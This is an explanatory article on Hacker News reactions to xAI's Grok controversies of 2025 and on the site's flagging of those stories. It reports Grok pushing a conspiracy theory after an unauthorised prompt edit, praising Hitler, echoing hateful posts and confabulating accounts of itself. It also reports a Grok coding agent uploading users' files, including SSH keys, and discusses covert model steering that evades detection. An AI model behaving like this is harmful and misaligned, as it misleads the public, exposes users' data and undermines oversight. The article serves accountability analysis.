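# How Hacker News reacted to xAI's Grok controversies of 2025

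## Hacker News, Grok and the dispute over flagged stories

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk. Three episodes in 2025 brought it bad publicity. In May it raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, in July it praised Hitler, and within days users noticed it looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Programmers argued about all three on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion forum run by the startup investor Y Combinator. They also argued about the forum itself, because many Grok stories posted there soon disappeared from view.

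### Grok and its instructions

"Grok" can refer to a language model, an app for talking to it, or the @grok bot, an account on Musk's social network X that answers users who tag it in a post. The May and July scandals began with the bot's public replies.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary sentences, that a chatbot's operator places before the user's message. The @grok bot's prompt included an instruction, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. An operator can rewrite such a line without retraining the model, so when Grok misbehaved, programmers suspected the prompt early.

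The main events of 2025 ran as follows.

- Early 2025: Grok appeared for a short time to censor unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump, according to a TechCrunch passage that a commenter quoted in *'Improved' Grok Criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish Executives'* (Hacker News, July 2025).
- 14 May: the "white genocide" replies. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
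- 4 to 8 July: over the holiday weekend xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. On the Tuesday the @grok bot posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, and the Grok team deleted several of the posts, as CBS News reported in *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*.
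- 9 July: Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, in an hour-long demonstration that never mentioned the previous day's posts, according to Axios, in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).
- 15 July: xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when users asked what it thought, searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison reproduced the statement, in which xAI also said it had changed the prompts.

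### How a story rises or sinks

Hacker News readers give stories points by upvoting them, and they can't downvote stories. According to the site's FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of its age, so a story needs steady votes to stay near the top. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis, says the exponent is known as "gravity". User flags, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights on particular accounts and sites, and moderators also affect the ranking.

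A flag is a reader's vote that a submission doesn't belong on the site. According to Wikipedia's *Hacker News*, users need only 30 "karma" to flag a story, compared with 501 to downvote a comment. Karma is roughly the upvotes a person has received minus the downvotes. A story with enough flags is labeled "flagged", and flags can also kill it. A dead story is visible only to users who have changed a setting in their profile, and nobody can comment on it. If enough users vouch for a dead story, it comes back.

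The site also buries reposts of a story that has had significant attention within about the past year. The moderators can override much of this, and they sometimes switch off flags that they consider unfair. Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang", does most of the explaining in public. Y Combinator owns and funds the site, but the FAQ describes the team as editorially independent.

### The complaints of May and July

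In May the complaint was that flags and the duplicate rule worked together. A commenter in *Grok's white genocide fixation caused by 'unauthorized modification'* (Hacker News, May 2025) counted five submissions of the story and said that one had been flagged and four marked as duplicates. In *XAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa*, from the same month, a commenter asked why users had flagged the thread. Another suggested that it was because there was a parallel discussion, and added that people there were giving this thread as the reason for flagging that one. Users had flagged both. If the commenters were right, users misused the duplicate rule by citing each thread as a reason to flag the other.

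The complaints returned in July. Under the "Jewish executives" story, a commenter called the flag "rather telling", and another replied that every such story got flagged. After the Hitler posts, a commenter in *Grok, Elon Musk's AI Chatbot, Shares Antisemitic Posts on X* (Hacker News, July 2025) wrote that people had submitted the news from various outlets and it kept vanishing. Neither July thread shows a reply from a moderator.

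Commenters disagreed about who was responsible for the flagging. Some blamed Musk's supporters or bots. Others blamed the site's owners, and one wrote of a "sustained effort" by people with a stake in Hacker News and Y Combinator. Another commenter thought many readers no longer wanted to see anything connected with X, because Musk's ties to the American government turned those discussions into fights about the government. Several people said users would not have flagged the same story about another company, and one linked to a 2024 thread about Google's Gemini image generator that had reached the front page.

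Gackle replied briefly in the "unauthorized modification" thread. He answered the charge against the owners with "That's incorrect. It's user flags." He told another critic that the thread's own low quality was enough to explain why users flag such posts.

He had a point about the quality of the comments. About twenty in that thread are a digression on time zones, which began when somebody noticed that xAI had written "PST" in a month when California is on daylight time, and much of the rest consists of jokes about Musk. But the thread also contains a real argument about who can change a production prompt and how, which is a subject for programmers. Flagging may also partly explain the bad comments. A commenter had made that case to Gackle in February 2025, in *Teen on Musk's DOGE team graduated from 'The Com'*, a thread about the cost-cutting office that Musk then led in the US government.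 The commenter wrote that stories about Musk rarely survived long enough to get past the first fifteen minutes of "irrational blathering".

### Were the owners or Musk's supporters behind it?

That February thread contains the best evidence against the theory that the owners were protecting Musk. Gackle agreed that users were heavily flagging stories about Musk, and said the moderators had turned off the flags on "quite a few" of them. He listed 23 threads from the preceding month, with more than 13,000 comments by his count, and said some had spent 22 or 26 hours on the front page.

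None of the 23 titles on the list is about Grok, however. Only seven name Musk or his office, and most of the others concern research agencies, public data and the federal workforce. The list shows that moderators rescued some political stories in February, but not whether they rescued any Grok story in May or July. Gackle didn't say in May whether they had considered doing so.

In February, one reader also argued that a discussion people can find only by searching for it might as well be hidden, however many comments it collects. Gackle thought that was probably right, but didn't see what the moderators could do about it. When another reader said they had watched stories with "Musk" or "DOGE" in the headline collect flags within minutes, at hours when no moderator was around to intervene, Gackle called this a weakness too.

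Gackle's explanation leaves room for flagging by Musk's supporters. In February, he wrote that flags on a long-running political subject come from a coalition of people who oppose a story politically and people who want to keep the site from being overwhelmed by political fights. By his account, neither group could sink the stories alone. He repeated this in December 2025, adding that the flaggers are almost always established accounts, so he doubts they are fake or paid. Moderators usually revoke flagging rights from an account that flags only political stories and always from the same side. Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* also describes moderators reviewing flags and revoking the privilege.

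If accurate, this explanation supports much of the complaint. If neither group is strong enough alone, a story goes down only when partisan users help flag it. Assuming the Grok stories followed the usual pattern, which nobody outside the site can confirm, the commenters who blamed Musk's supporters would be right that the stories would have stayed up without those supporters' flags, though other users' flags were also needed.

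In January 2026 Gackle tested the idea on a different political story by checking every account that had flagged it. About half a dozen, a small fraction of the total, seemed to flag only for political reasons. He then posted examples of what the other accounts had flagged, including an introduction to PostgreSQL indexes, a guide to werewolf romance and a report on Ozempic and American diets.

This is more than most forums would do, and it counts against the idea of an organised brigade, but it's a weak test of motive. The list pools all the accounts, so a reader can't see what any one person flags. Someone who usually flags spam can also flag a story because it embarrasses a politician they like. Gackle's check catches people who flag only for partisan reasons, but it would miss occasional partisans, who may be the larger group. Half a dozen partisans among "many" flaggers is also hard to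 reconcile with the February claim that the other group was too small to act alone, unless occasional partisans make up the difference or the two cases differed.

In *Stories removed from the Hacker News Front Page, updated in real time* (Hacker News, January 2026), one commenter directly supports the explanation that tired readers are flagging these stories. They say they flag threads on American current events because every one they see becomes a "train wreck". Another commenter there describes what looks like a double standard, in which new Grok releases get a cheerful discussion while well-researched articles on Grok's politics get flagged. That pattern would fit partisan flagging, but it would also fit readers flagging whatever they expect to start a fight, since a product launch is less likely to start one. The Gemini comparison is also inconclusive because it is a single case from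 before Musk's time in government.

In December, Gackle made a broader defence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argued that most political stories ought to attract flags, because without flags Hacker News would become a current-affairs site. Moderators turn flags off when a story brings significant new information, appeals to intellectual curiosity, could lead to a substantive discussion and doesn't follow too many others like it. He wrote that anyone who wants a different policy has to base their argument on the site's purpose.

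The May story was a strong candidate by those criteria because it was new and concerned a technical failure in a widely used AI product. One commenter wondered what could be on topic if this wasn't. It was less clear whether the story would lead to a substantive discussion, which moderators have to guess in advance. The July stories were less novel, since each appeared among several versions of the same news, but the underlying event was no less technical.

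### What outsiders can check

An outsider can see a story's points, comments and rank, and whether it is labeled "flagged". Flagged stories also stay on a page called "active", which many readers never open. For *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, Drew DeVault (2017) sampled the front page every five minutes and the top 500 stories every half hour, recording each story's score, rank and status. He then compared each story's actual rank with the rank predicted by the published formula. A large gap suggests that something other than votes affected the rank, but it doesn't show what that was.

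The site's public data feed is little help with the disputed stories. In a comment Willison quoted on his blog, Gackle explained that the site had removed dead posts, and eventually flagged ones, from the feed because other sites were displaying them as normal posts. Independent trackers also have gaps. In the January 2026 thread about one tracker, a commenter couldn't find a particular flagged story in its archive. Another commenter went through the removals and recognised most of them as duplicates.

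Only the moderators can see how many flags a story received, who cast them and when, and which accounts have lost the right to flag. A commenter in that thread asked for public flag counts, and another asked for a notice on stories whose flags the moderators had turned off. In the same thread, a second moderator, who posts as tomhow, restated the policy that moderators reverse unfair flags and disable flagging for people who flag out of political disagreement. Outsiders cannot check how the moderators apply this policy or work out what share of the flags on the Grok stories came from admirers of Musk.

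All this limits what the threads can show about developers' opinions. Points show that readers wanted a story seen, not that they agreed with it. A low score may mean little interest, or that flags removed the story from view before most people saw it. The scores were also recorded at different times after submission, so ranking the incidents by them would be a mistake. The New York Times story about the antisemitic posts had 20 points after four hours, and the Verge story about the "unauthorized modification" had 163 after nine hours. The "Jewish executives" story had 110 after seven months, and the Ars Technica story on "white genocide" had 224 after eight months.

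The comments are also a skewed sample. People who dislike political threads flag them and leave, so a disproportionate share of those who comment wanted to argue. One person wrote five of the comments under the Verge story. Nobody checks whether commenters write software. A thread can't show what share of programmers blamed Musk, but it does record the explanations some of them offered and their reasons, often within hours of the event and before xAI had disclosed much.

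## May 2025: the "white genocide" replies and control of the system prompt

For several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, people who tagged the @grok bot often got an answer about South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another asked about a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Someone who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC reporters reproduced the behavior.

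"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, face deliberate extermination. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has often promoted it. A commenter in the Ars Technica thread looked up the police statistics for the last three months of 2024 and found that 12 of the country's 6,953 murder victims were linked to farms or smallholdings, and that one of those 12 was a farmer.

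Grok mostly didn't argue for the "white genocide" theory. When someone asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it wrote that the claim of genocide was "highly debated" and went through the evidence each side cites. If a user complained, it apologized for straying and then immediately returned to farm attacks. A commenter in *Grok answers unrelated queries with long paragraphs about "white genocide"* (Hacker News, May 2025) followed one exchange for two more rounds, by which point Grok seemed to be citing the post it had been asked to check as evidence for that same post.

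The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a parody. Late on Thursday xAI put out a short statement. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, which had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had got round the company's existing review process for prompts. xAI made three promises:

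- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### Why programmers suspected the prompt

Before xAI said anything, many commenters on Hacker News had concluded that the system prompt was causing Grok's "white genocide" replies. In the Ars Technica thread, one commenter asked for a "non-tinfoil hat" account of how a company would produce such replies, and whether it would train a LoRA (a small set of extra weights that attaches to a finished model) or just change the system prompt. Another replied that it was "clearly a ham-handed system prompt", reasoning that the subject kept coming up because the prompt is always in context.

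The argument is good because the model receives the system prompt along with every question, including the ones about baseball. If xAI had instead trained Grok on material about South Africa, the effect would usually show up when somebody asked about South Africa. Retraining also takes longer than editing a prompt, and this behavior came and went within a day. According to Platformer, two computer scientists made a similar point to 404 Media, saying that someone would edit the prompt if they wanted a very fast change and didn't care what else it broke.

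The bot's skepticism is also consistent with someone having given it an instruction. A commenter in the thread on xAI's explanation argued that a model trained on the internet would answer this way if somebody ordered it to "always tell the truth about white genocide". The order would change what the bot talked about but not what it had learned about the claim.

Some commenters also took the bot's own output as proof, because in a few replies it wrote that it had been "instructed to accept as real" the claim of genocide. It even gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the new instruction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chatbots invent explanations of their own behavior. One commenter wondered whether a user had given the bot those "facts" earlier in the conversation.

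Commenters had other theories on the first day. One thought text was leaking into the conversation, perhaps from the user's feed, since the arrival of white South African refugees in the United States was in the news. This was a reasonable theory for a bot that reads live posts, and nobody outside xAI could rule it out that afternoon. Another commenter blamed reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. Fortune (2025) reported that Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, also publicly said the behavior looked like the result of a "recently applied patch". Commenters who accused him of protecting Musk on Hacker News had the same suspicion.

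Several people compared the episode to "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration by the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers found the features inside their chatbot Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and turned them up. When asked how to spend $10, this version of Claude suggested driving over the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration complicates the argument that Grok's system prompt was responsible, because it shows that a model can keep bringing up a subject without any instruction in its context. The main reason to doubt this explanation for Grok is that finding the right internal features would have taken someone at xAI much more effort than adding a sentence to the prompt.

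### The edits that nobody would notice

The comparison also raised a new concern, with one commenter calling the Anthropic technique a potentially "harder to expose, harder to jailbreak" way to influence a model's leanings. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, but amplifying a feature adds no text for them to extract.

On the first day, one commenter said it was obvious when Musk tried to tweak Grok, and found this reassuring. Others thought this reasoning was backwards, because the changes people notice will tend to be the crude ones. In the thread on xAI's explanation, a commenter asked, "How many times was the system prompt successfully changed with something more subtle" without anyone noticing?

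In the Ars Technica thread, this became an argument about the whole industry. A commenter asked what stops Meta from training its Llama models to favor Meta slightly. Llama's weights are public, but it is hard to detect a bias by inspecting them. Replies suggested that researchers might find the work distasteful, that such a change would need a group of people, any of whom could talk to the press, and that users might leave if they found out. The objections were that employees sign confidentiality agreements, that most users would never hear of the change, and that some would be delighted by it. Another commenter doubted that companies have this much control, since Musk had seemed surprised that Grok's answers didn't match his opinions.

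By May, one quieter edit to Grok's system prompt was already known. In February 2025, users found a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that "mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune reported at the time that xAI's Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He described the employee as formerly of OpenAI and said they hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

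The February line was much harder to notice than the May one because it removed an answer instead of inserting one. A user who didn't ask about misinformation would see nothing strange. People caught it because Grok's prompt was visible to users, and Babuschkin cited this as proof that the system was working. Openness did help, but the edit had still reached production without confirmation from anyone, three months before xAI promised to prevent that.

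Some evidence also suggests that the prompt wasn't the only control. The Decoder reported that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that further training or adjustments to the model's output probabilities could explain the difference. When someone asked for openness about such controls as well, Babuschkin answered "Good point." The tests don't establish that anyone softened the answers on purpose, since an ordinary model update or different search results could have the same effect. But they show that someone who watches only the prompt can miss a change in Grok's answers.

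### Who made the change?

In a late comment in the thread on xAI's explanation, one user asked how many layers of control you would want over the system prompt if you were responsible for a company's flagship chatbot. The user concluded that either there was no rogue employee or xAI "doesn't know how to ship production code".

The first option is less damaging to xAI than it sounds, because xAI didn't mention a rogue employee in its statement. The phrase came from Grok's reply to a user that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. News organizations added a similar detail, as when the Associated Press story that Newsday (2025) carried attributed the change to "an employee at xAI". xAI itself didn't say who had made the change, and came closest when it promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. That statement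 is compatible with an executive having skipped the review, which is roughly what one commenter meant by suggesting "rogue employer" as a correction.

The second option is more convincing. Many companies let a few people bypass review in an emergency, so one bypass doesn't prove that nobody at xAI can ship software. But this was the second unapproved prompt edit in three months, and Grok posted the resulting replies publicly for hours.

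Commenters disagreed about how serious the access was. One argued that if advanced AI is a matter of national security, as the industry claims, a rogue actor inside xAI should be a bigger scandal than Musk making the change himself. Another replied that the person had only altered a setting in the bot's requests to the model, which is very different from stealing the model. The reply seems right about the security risk, but a setting that controls what a bot tells the public is still worth protecting.

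Most of the thread assumed that Musk had done it. The reasons were circumstantial:

- He cared about the subject. The day before the incident he had shared a post containing misinformation about South Africa, according to Gizmodo.
- The edit happened in the middle of the night, and commenters joked about how few people at the company had a South African background, the authority to change production and a habit of being awake at 3 AM.
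- Whoever did it seemed to have high-level access and no patience for testing. The commenter who made this point added that Musk "certainly isn't the only person that could match this description".
- xAI didn't announce that it had fired anybody.

One person doubted that Musk would know how to change a prompt. Others reasonably replied that it might be a box on an internal web page or a text file. But if almost anyone with the right login could have made the edit, its ease is no evidence that Musk in particular did. His opinions are weak evidence too, since an employee could share them or hope to please him. Someone in the first thread thought the bot's skeptical replies cleared Musk because they undercut his position, but a person who writes a bad prompt can get a result they didn't want.

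Some commenters doubted that a rogue employee was responsible because xAI hadn't announced a firing. Another replied that no company likes to discuss such things in public, so the silence was weak evidence. This commenter asked whether Apple had announced any firings when iPhone dictation confused "Trump" with "racist", or Google when its Gemini image generator wouldn't produce pictures of white people. Others called the comparison unfair, arguing that Musk has a record of publicly attacking individuals and would have named a culprit if he had one. Another commenter pointed out that Google hadn't blamed a rogue employee, and that dictation isn't Apple's core product in the way a chatbot is xAI's.

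I would not put much weight on a theory of what Musk would have done.<br>

The objection is valid on the narrow point, since a company's silence about a dismissal is weak evidence of anything. It is less convincing as a defense of xAI, because Google's failure came from how it had built and tuned a product, while xAI said somebody had bypassed its controls, which raises the question of who did it.

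Other commenters suggested different explanations. One was sure that an employee who hated Musk had made the edit before quitting, but another replied that xAI would have said so if that were true. Someone else suggested sabotage by a person who feared that a subtler version would go unnoticed. Another guessed that Musk's layoffs at Twitter (now X) had left change control so poor that there was no audit trail. xAI did give a time for the edit, so it presumably had some record, but that record might not show who was using the account.

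xAI gave no name, and nobody has publicly identified the person since.

### Does a public prompt prove anything?

xAI most visibly kept its promise to publish its prompts, putting up a repository within days of the incident. In the 39-point thread *Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and grok bot on X* (Hacker News, May 2025), one commenter called this a "very good move" whatever one thinks of Musk, and hoped other companies would follow. Another suspected that the openness was fake but liked the pressure it put on OpenAI.

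xAI was not the first frontier AI company to make its system prompts public, although Neowin (2025) described it as the first. Willison has noted that Anthropic's archive of Claude's prompts goes back to July 2024.

The critics' main objection was that a public repository "makes absolutely no guarantee" that its contents are what the owner runs in production, as one commenter wrote in *X Reveals Grok System Prompt: Told to Push 'White Genocide' in All Replies* (Hacker News, May 2025). If xAI's servers took their prompts from the repository, an employee who wanted to change Grok's instructions would have to do so in public, with a date on the change. But if employees copy the prompts over by hand, the repository shows only what they chose to copy and when they copied it. The same commenter noticed that the repository held a single commit, or saved set of changes, so readers couldn't see what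 the South Africa edit had looked like.

Musk had earlier released the code of X's recommendation algorithm with some fanfare, but by May 2025 commenters were pointing out that nobody had updated it for about two years. One said that Musk, when asked, had promised a newer version that never arrived.

Commenters also kept linking to "PR 3", the third pull request on the new repository. A pull request is a change that an outsider proposes and a maintainer can accept, or "merge". PR 3 was a provocation about white genocide, and an xAI employee merged it. Someone then reverted it and reset the repository, apparently before it could affect the live bot, according to the discussion in *The Utter Flimsiness of XAI's Processes* (Hacker News, May 2025). One commenter guessed that the employee had merged it as a joke. Another found the incident uninteresting, because a merge with no effect only showed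 that the repository wasn't part of xAI's real process.

That reply is correct, but it helps the critics. If the repository had controlled the bot, the merge would have been another review failure, days after xAI had promised to tighten its reviews. Because the repository didn't control the bot, readers can learn little from the merge about how xAI reviews production changes, or from the repository about what is in production. The reset may also be why a reader found only one commit a few days later.

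In July 2025 xAI quoted prompt lines that had never appeared in the repository, and Willison urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would have kept xAI from forgetting to publish changes, but outsiders would still have had to trust that it had no other prompt. They could, however, compare the published text with whatever they got Grok to recite, as users had gotten it to do in February.

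### July 2026: Grok Build

xAI answered another backlash by publishing code in July 2026. Grok Build is its coding agent, a program that runs in a developer's terminal and writes or edits software. Users discovered that running it in a directory could upload the entire directory to xAI's cloud storage. One reported that he had started it in his home directory and watched it send off his SSH keys (the credentials for logging in to other machines), his password manager's database and his photos, as Willison recounted.

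xAI disabled the uploads, and Musk promised to delete everything that users had already sent. On 15 July the company released the tool's source code, 844,530 lines of it, under a license that lets anyone reuse it. Willison presumed that the aim was to regain trust. He found remnants of the upload code, now disabled, and once again a single commit with no history.

Hacker News was much more welcoming this time. *Grok Build is open source* (Hacker News, July 2026) had 530 points after 18 hours, and a long part of the discussion was about how to align Thai and Chinese characters in text diagrams. Several people praised the tool or the model behind it, including a self-described "anti-Musk zealot" who now pays for a subscription. One skeptic called the release "the tactical thing" rather than the right thing, a way out for a company with little market share that had been caught taking users'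 data. Another noted that OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, had been open source from the start.

When a commenter called the uploads a mistake, others asked how anyone uploads people's files by accident. Someone replied that a naive implementation would send everything in the current directory. A critic answered that this explained the scale of the upload but not why xAI wanted the files.

Publishing this code did more for users than publishing the prompts had. Developers can read the source, compile it and run that version, so they can know what code is running on their own machines. Within a day, people had also made altered versions. One, named "gork", removed xAI's usage tracking and blocked its automatic updates, though a commenter predicted that all such versions would be dead in a year. The published code doesn't let anyone check whether the files Musk promised to delete are gone, because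 they were on xAI's servers.

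## July 2025: the "MechaHitler" posts and xAI's safety practices

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. By Sunday, a user had asked the @grok bot whether a "particular group" ran Hollywood and injected "subversive themes" into films. The bot answered yes and said that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership in major studios", as Ha (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*.

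The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. When a user asked in an antisemitic post who would best deal with "the problem" of Jewish people, Grok replied "Adolf Hitler, no question", according to Gizmodo. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a character in the video game Wolfenstein. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of its Nazi references were unprompted. Staff deleted posts, and xAI paused the bot's replies that evening. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and late that night he presented Grok 4.

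### Loaded questions and rewritten history

In June, Musk had said he would use the next Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. Several commenters in the "Jewish executives" thread linked Grok's new answers to this plan. One compared the plan to the "Information Purification Directives" in Apple's 1984 advertisement. Another argued that Musk had failed to make Grok repeat the "white genocide" claim in May and now had to change the record because no model trained on uncorrected data would agree with him.

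Commenters were right that Musk planned to retrain Grok on a rewritten corpus, since he had announced it. But the plan doesn't explain the Hollywood answers well, because retraining would produce a new model and, according to Willison, the bot that misbehaved was still Grok 3. The prompt is a likelier cause, since xAI changed it that weekend. One commenter asked which way the bot was supposed to lean, given that it had just blamed deaths in the Texas floods on cuts Musk had pushed. That answer is evidence against the bot having been tuned simply to flatter Musk, but it is consistent with instructions that favored provocative claims in general.

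Other commenters blamed the question. One said that asking about "a particular group" leads a chatbot to name one, and saw this as another case of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Somebody replied that Grok could have named "wealthy executives" or said that there was no such group. Another person quoted an exchange from the same article in which the user had asked only "once I know what?" under a post saying that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". In its answer, Grok listed anti-white stereotypes, forced diversity and historical revisionism.

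The second exchange doesn't fit the simple version of the loaded-question theory, since the question was neutral. The post above it, which wasn't neutral, seems to have influenced the bot's answer.

Two other comments defended Grok less successfully. One person said it wasn't hateful to observe that Jews had largely built Hollywood, and linked to a 2008 newspaper column on the subject by Joel Stein, who is Jewish. But the user had asked Grok about subversive themes, and Grok went on to credit "critics" who tie Jewish "overrepresentation" to progressive content. Another person asked Grok the article's questions and got fair answers, but didn't say whether they had used the app or the bot, which can have different instructions. A chatbot's answers also vary from one try to the next.

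### xAI's explanation and the missing line

On the night of 11 to 12 July, the Grok team posted an apology and an explanation. It said that an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July had changed an "upstream code path" for the bot, which presumably means software that assembles the bot's input before the model receives it. The update brought back a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

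To find the instructions responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behavior changes. Willison copied out the three lines that it blamed:

- The bot tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

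xAI said these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings users had shown earlier in a thread, including hate speech.

Outsiders had suspected different lines. On 10 July, Willison's best guess was two instructions in the published prompt that told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were "well substantiated". In the Hacker News discussion of Grok 4's launch, a commenter also treated an instruction about political correctness as the immediate cause of "MechaHitler".

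xAI later blamed a line about offending people who are "politically correct", but Willison found that this line didn't appear anywhere in the history of xAI's prompt repository. The repository did contain the "politically incorrect" line, which is easy to confuse with it. Anyone who checked the repository on 8 July would have found a plausible cause, but not the one xAI later named.

If xAI did the ablations properly, they are better evidence than anyone's guess. But xAI published no results, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on instructions they had never seen. The tests also don't rule out the published "politically incorrect" line as a cause. If removing one of the old lines stopped the bad replies, that line was needed to produce them, but the published line may have been needed too.

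The timeline also calls into question the round-the-clock monitoring that xAI had promised in May. The company said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The sixteen hours that began at 11 PM ended at 3 PM, so the bot kept posting for at least three hours after the company noticed.

### Training data, baiting or a deliberate change

Commenters in *Why Grok Fell in Love with Hitler* (Hacker News, July 2025), a thread with 31 points, had three main theories.

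Some commenters blamed extremist training data. "Garbage in, garbage out", one wrote. Others guessed that the data came from 4chan's politics board or X itself, and one described a loop in which X lets Nazi posts spread, xAI trains Grok on them, and Grok produces more. The person who submitted the story pointed out that nobody in the thread knew what the training data was. Outsiders still know little about it. The documentation xAI later published for Grok 4 lists only broad categories, such as public internet data and data from users or contractors.

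xAI's explanation is silent on training. But none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the model must have got the material from its training, from the posts in front of it, or from both. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued that nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism with a prompt tweak. Even if the prompt set Grok off, he thought, xAI must have a much looser approach to safety. He may overstate how robust the other models are, but an instruction to be blunt and match a post's tone shouldn't be enough to get praise of Hitler out of a well-trained chatbot.

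An anonymous source's account supports his view. The source, who had worked closely with Grok models, told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X seemed to lack basic controls, according to Futurism. Developers usually add these controls after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The account comes from only one person, but if it is right, the commenters were looking at the wrong stage.

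The second theory was that users had baited Grok. One commenter thought a few people had provoked it to generate "ragebait" traffic and the press had then amplified the results. Another, in the thread on the New York Times story, suspected a concerted effort by a group. A commenter objected that many of the Hitler references were "kinda out of the blue" and that the bot had brought up the name first. Musk's remark that Grok was "too compliant" did not address who had made it that way. In xAI's account, users did play a part, since the bot echoed their posts, but xAI blamed the instruction to echo them.

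The third theory came from the article under discussion, a Politico interview with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. He presumed that the outcome "was not deliberate, but it was the consequence of something that was deliberate". A commenter called this pure speculation and asked what it meant. Somebody took it to mean that a person at xAI had "turned the dial to the right" without realizing how far.

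This is the closest of the three to xAI's account, although xAI describes a different accident. Someone at xAI must have deliberately written the line about offending people at some point, but the company says nobody meant to bring it back in July.

Even if xAI's account is accurate, it can't explain the Hollywood answers, which appeared on 6 July, because the code change came late on 7 July. The new published prompt is the obvious candidate. Grok's odd phrase "Critics substantiate" may echo the prompt's condition that claims be "well substantiated", but a single word is weak evidence. Grok could also have been following the user's lead without any special instruction.

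### Was Grok another Tay?

The posts reminded several people of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had made racist nine years earlier. One commenter objected that Tay, unlike large language models, was "actually training off its interactions with users" in a process that never stopped.

The correction is right that a post to the @grok bot didn't change the model's weights, so users couldn't teach it something that it would later repeat to strangers. But the comparison is stronger than the reply suggests. The bot read the posts in a thread before answering, and xAI said an instruction had told it to match them, so hostile users could still shape its answers within that thread.

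Posts could also affect Grok's answers to other people through search. In mid-July users found that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, gave its surname as "Hitler". A commenter in *Grok 4 Heavy ($300/mo) returns its surname and no other text: "Hitler"* (Hacker News, July 2025) explained that the model was searching the web for information about itself and finding news about "MechaHitler". Others thought somebody had rigged the answer with an earlier prompt. One person pasted in Grok's claim that it had picked the name as a deliberate response to a provocative question, and another suspected that Grok had confabulated this. On 15 July xAI confirmed the search explanation. It fixed the problem by editing the prompt again, this time to tell Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

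### Could a business rely on it?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4 at 73 on its index, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 70. Much of the Hacker News discussion of the launch was about whether such results were real. Some commenters suspected that xAI had trained on the test questions, and a few said that earlier versions of Grok had beaten Claude and Gemini on benchmarks but given worse answers in practice. One person who runs a benchmark based on the New York Times puzzle Connections recalculated the scores using only the newest 100 puzzles, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them, and found that Grok 4 still led.

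Commenters cited the scandal as a reason to hold back from a product that many of them found impressive. One looked forward to trying the same techniques once a company with less "baggage" had adopted them. A self-described huge fan of Musk said Musk was now building powerful AI without effective control over it, as he had accused OpenAI's Sam Altman of doing. A third wrote that people used to assume a smart AI would also be moral, but that these systems can be both capable and unpleasant.

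A business has to answer for whatever its chatbot tells customers. In the surname thread, which had 96 points, a commenter asked "why would I build a product on this service?", although they believed xAI was introducing an aligned version for commercial use. Others noted that the US Department of Defense had just signed a contract with xAI. Willison was impressed by the model and thought its price was competitive, but he wrote that "absurd self-inflicted mistakes" don't build developers' trust.

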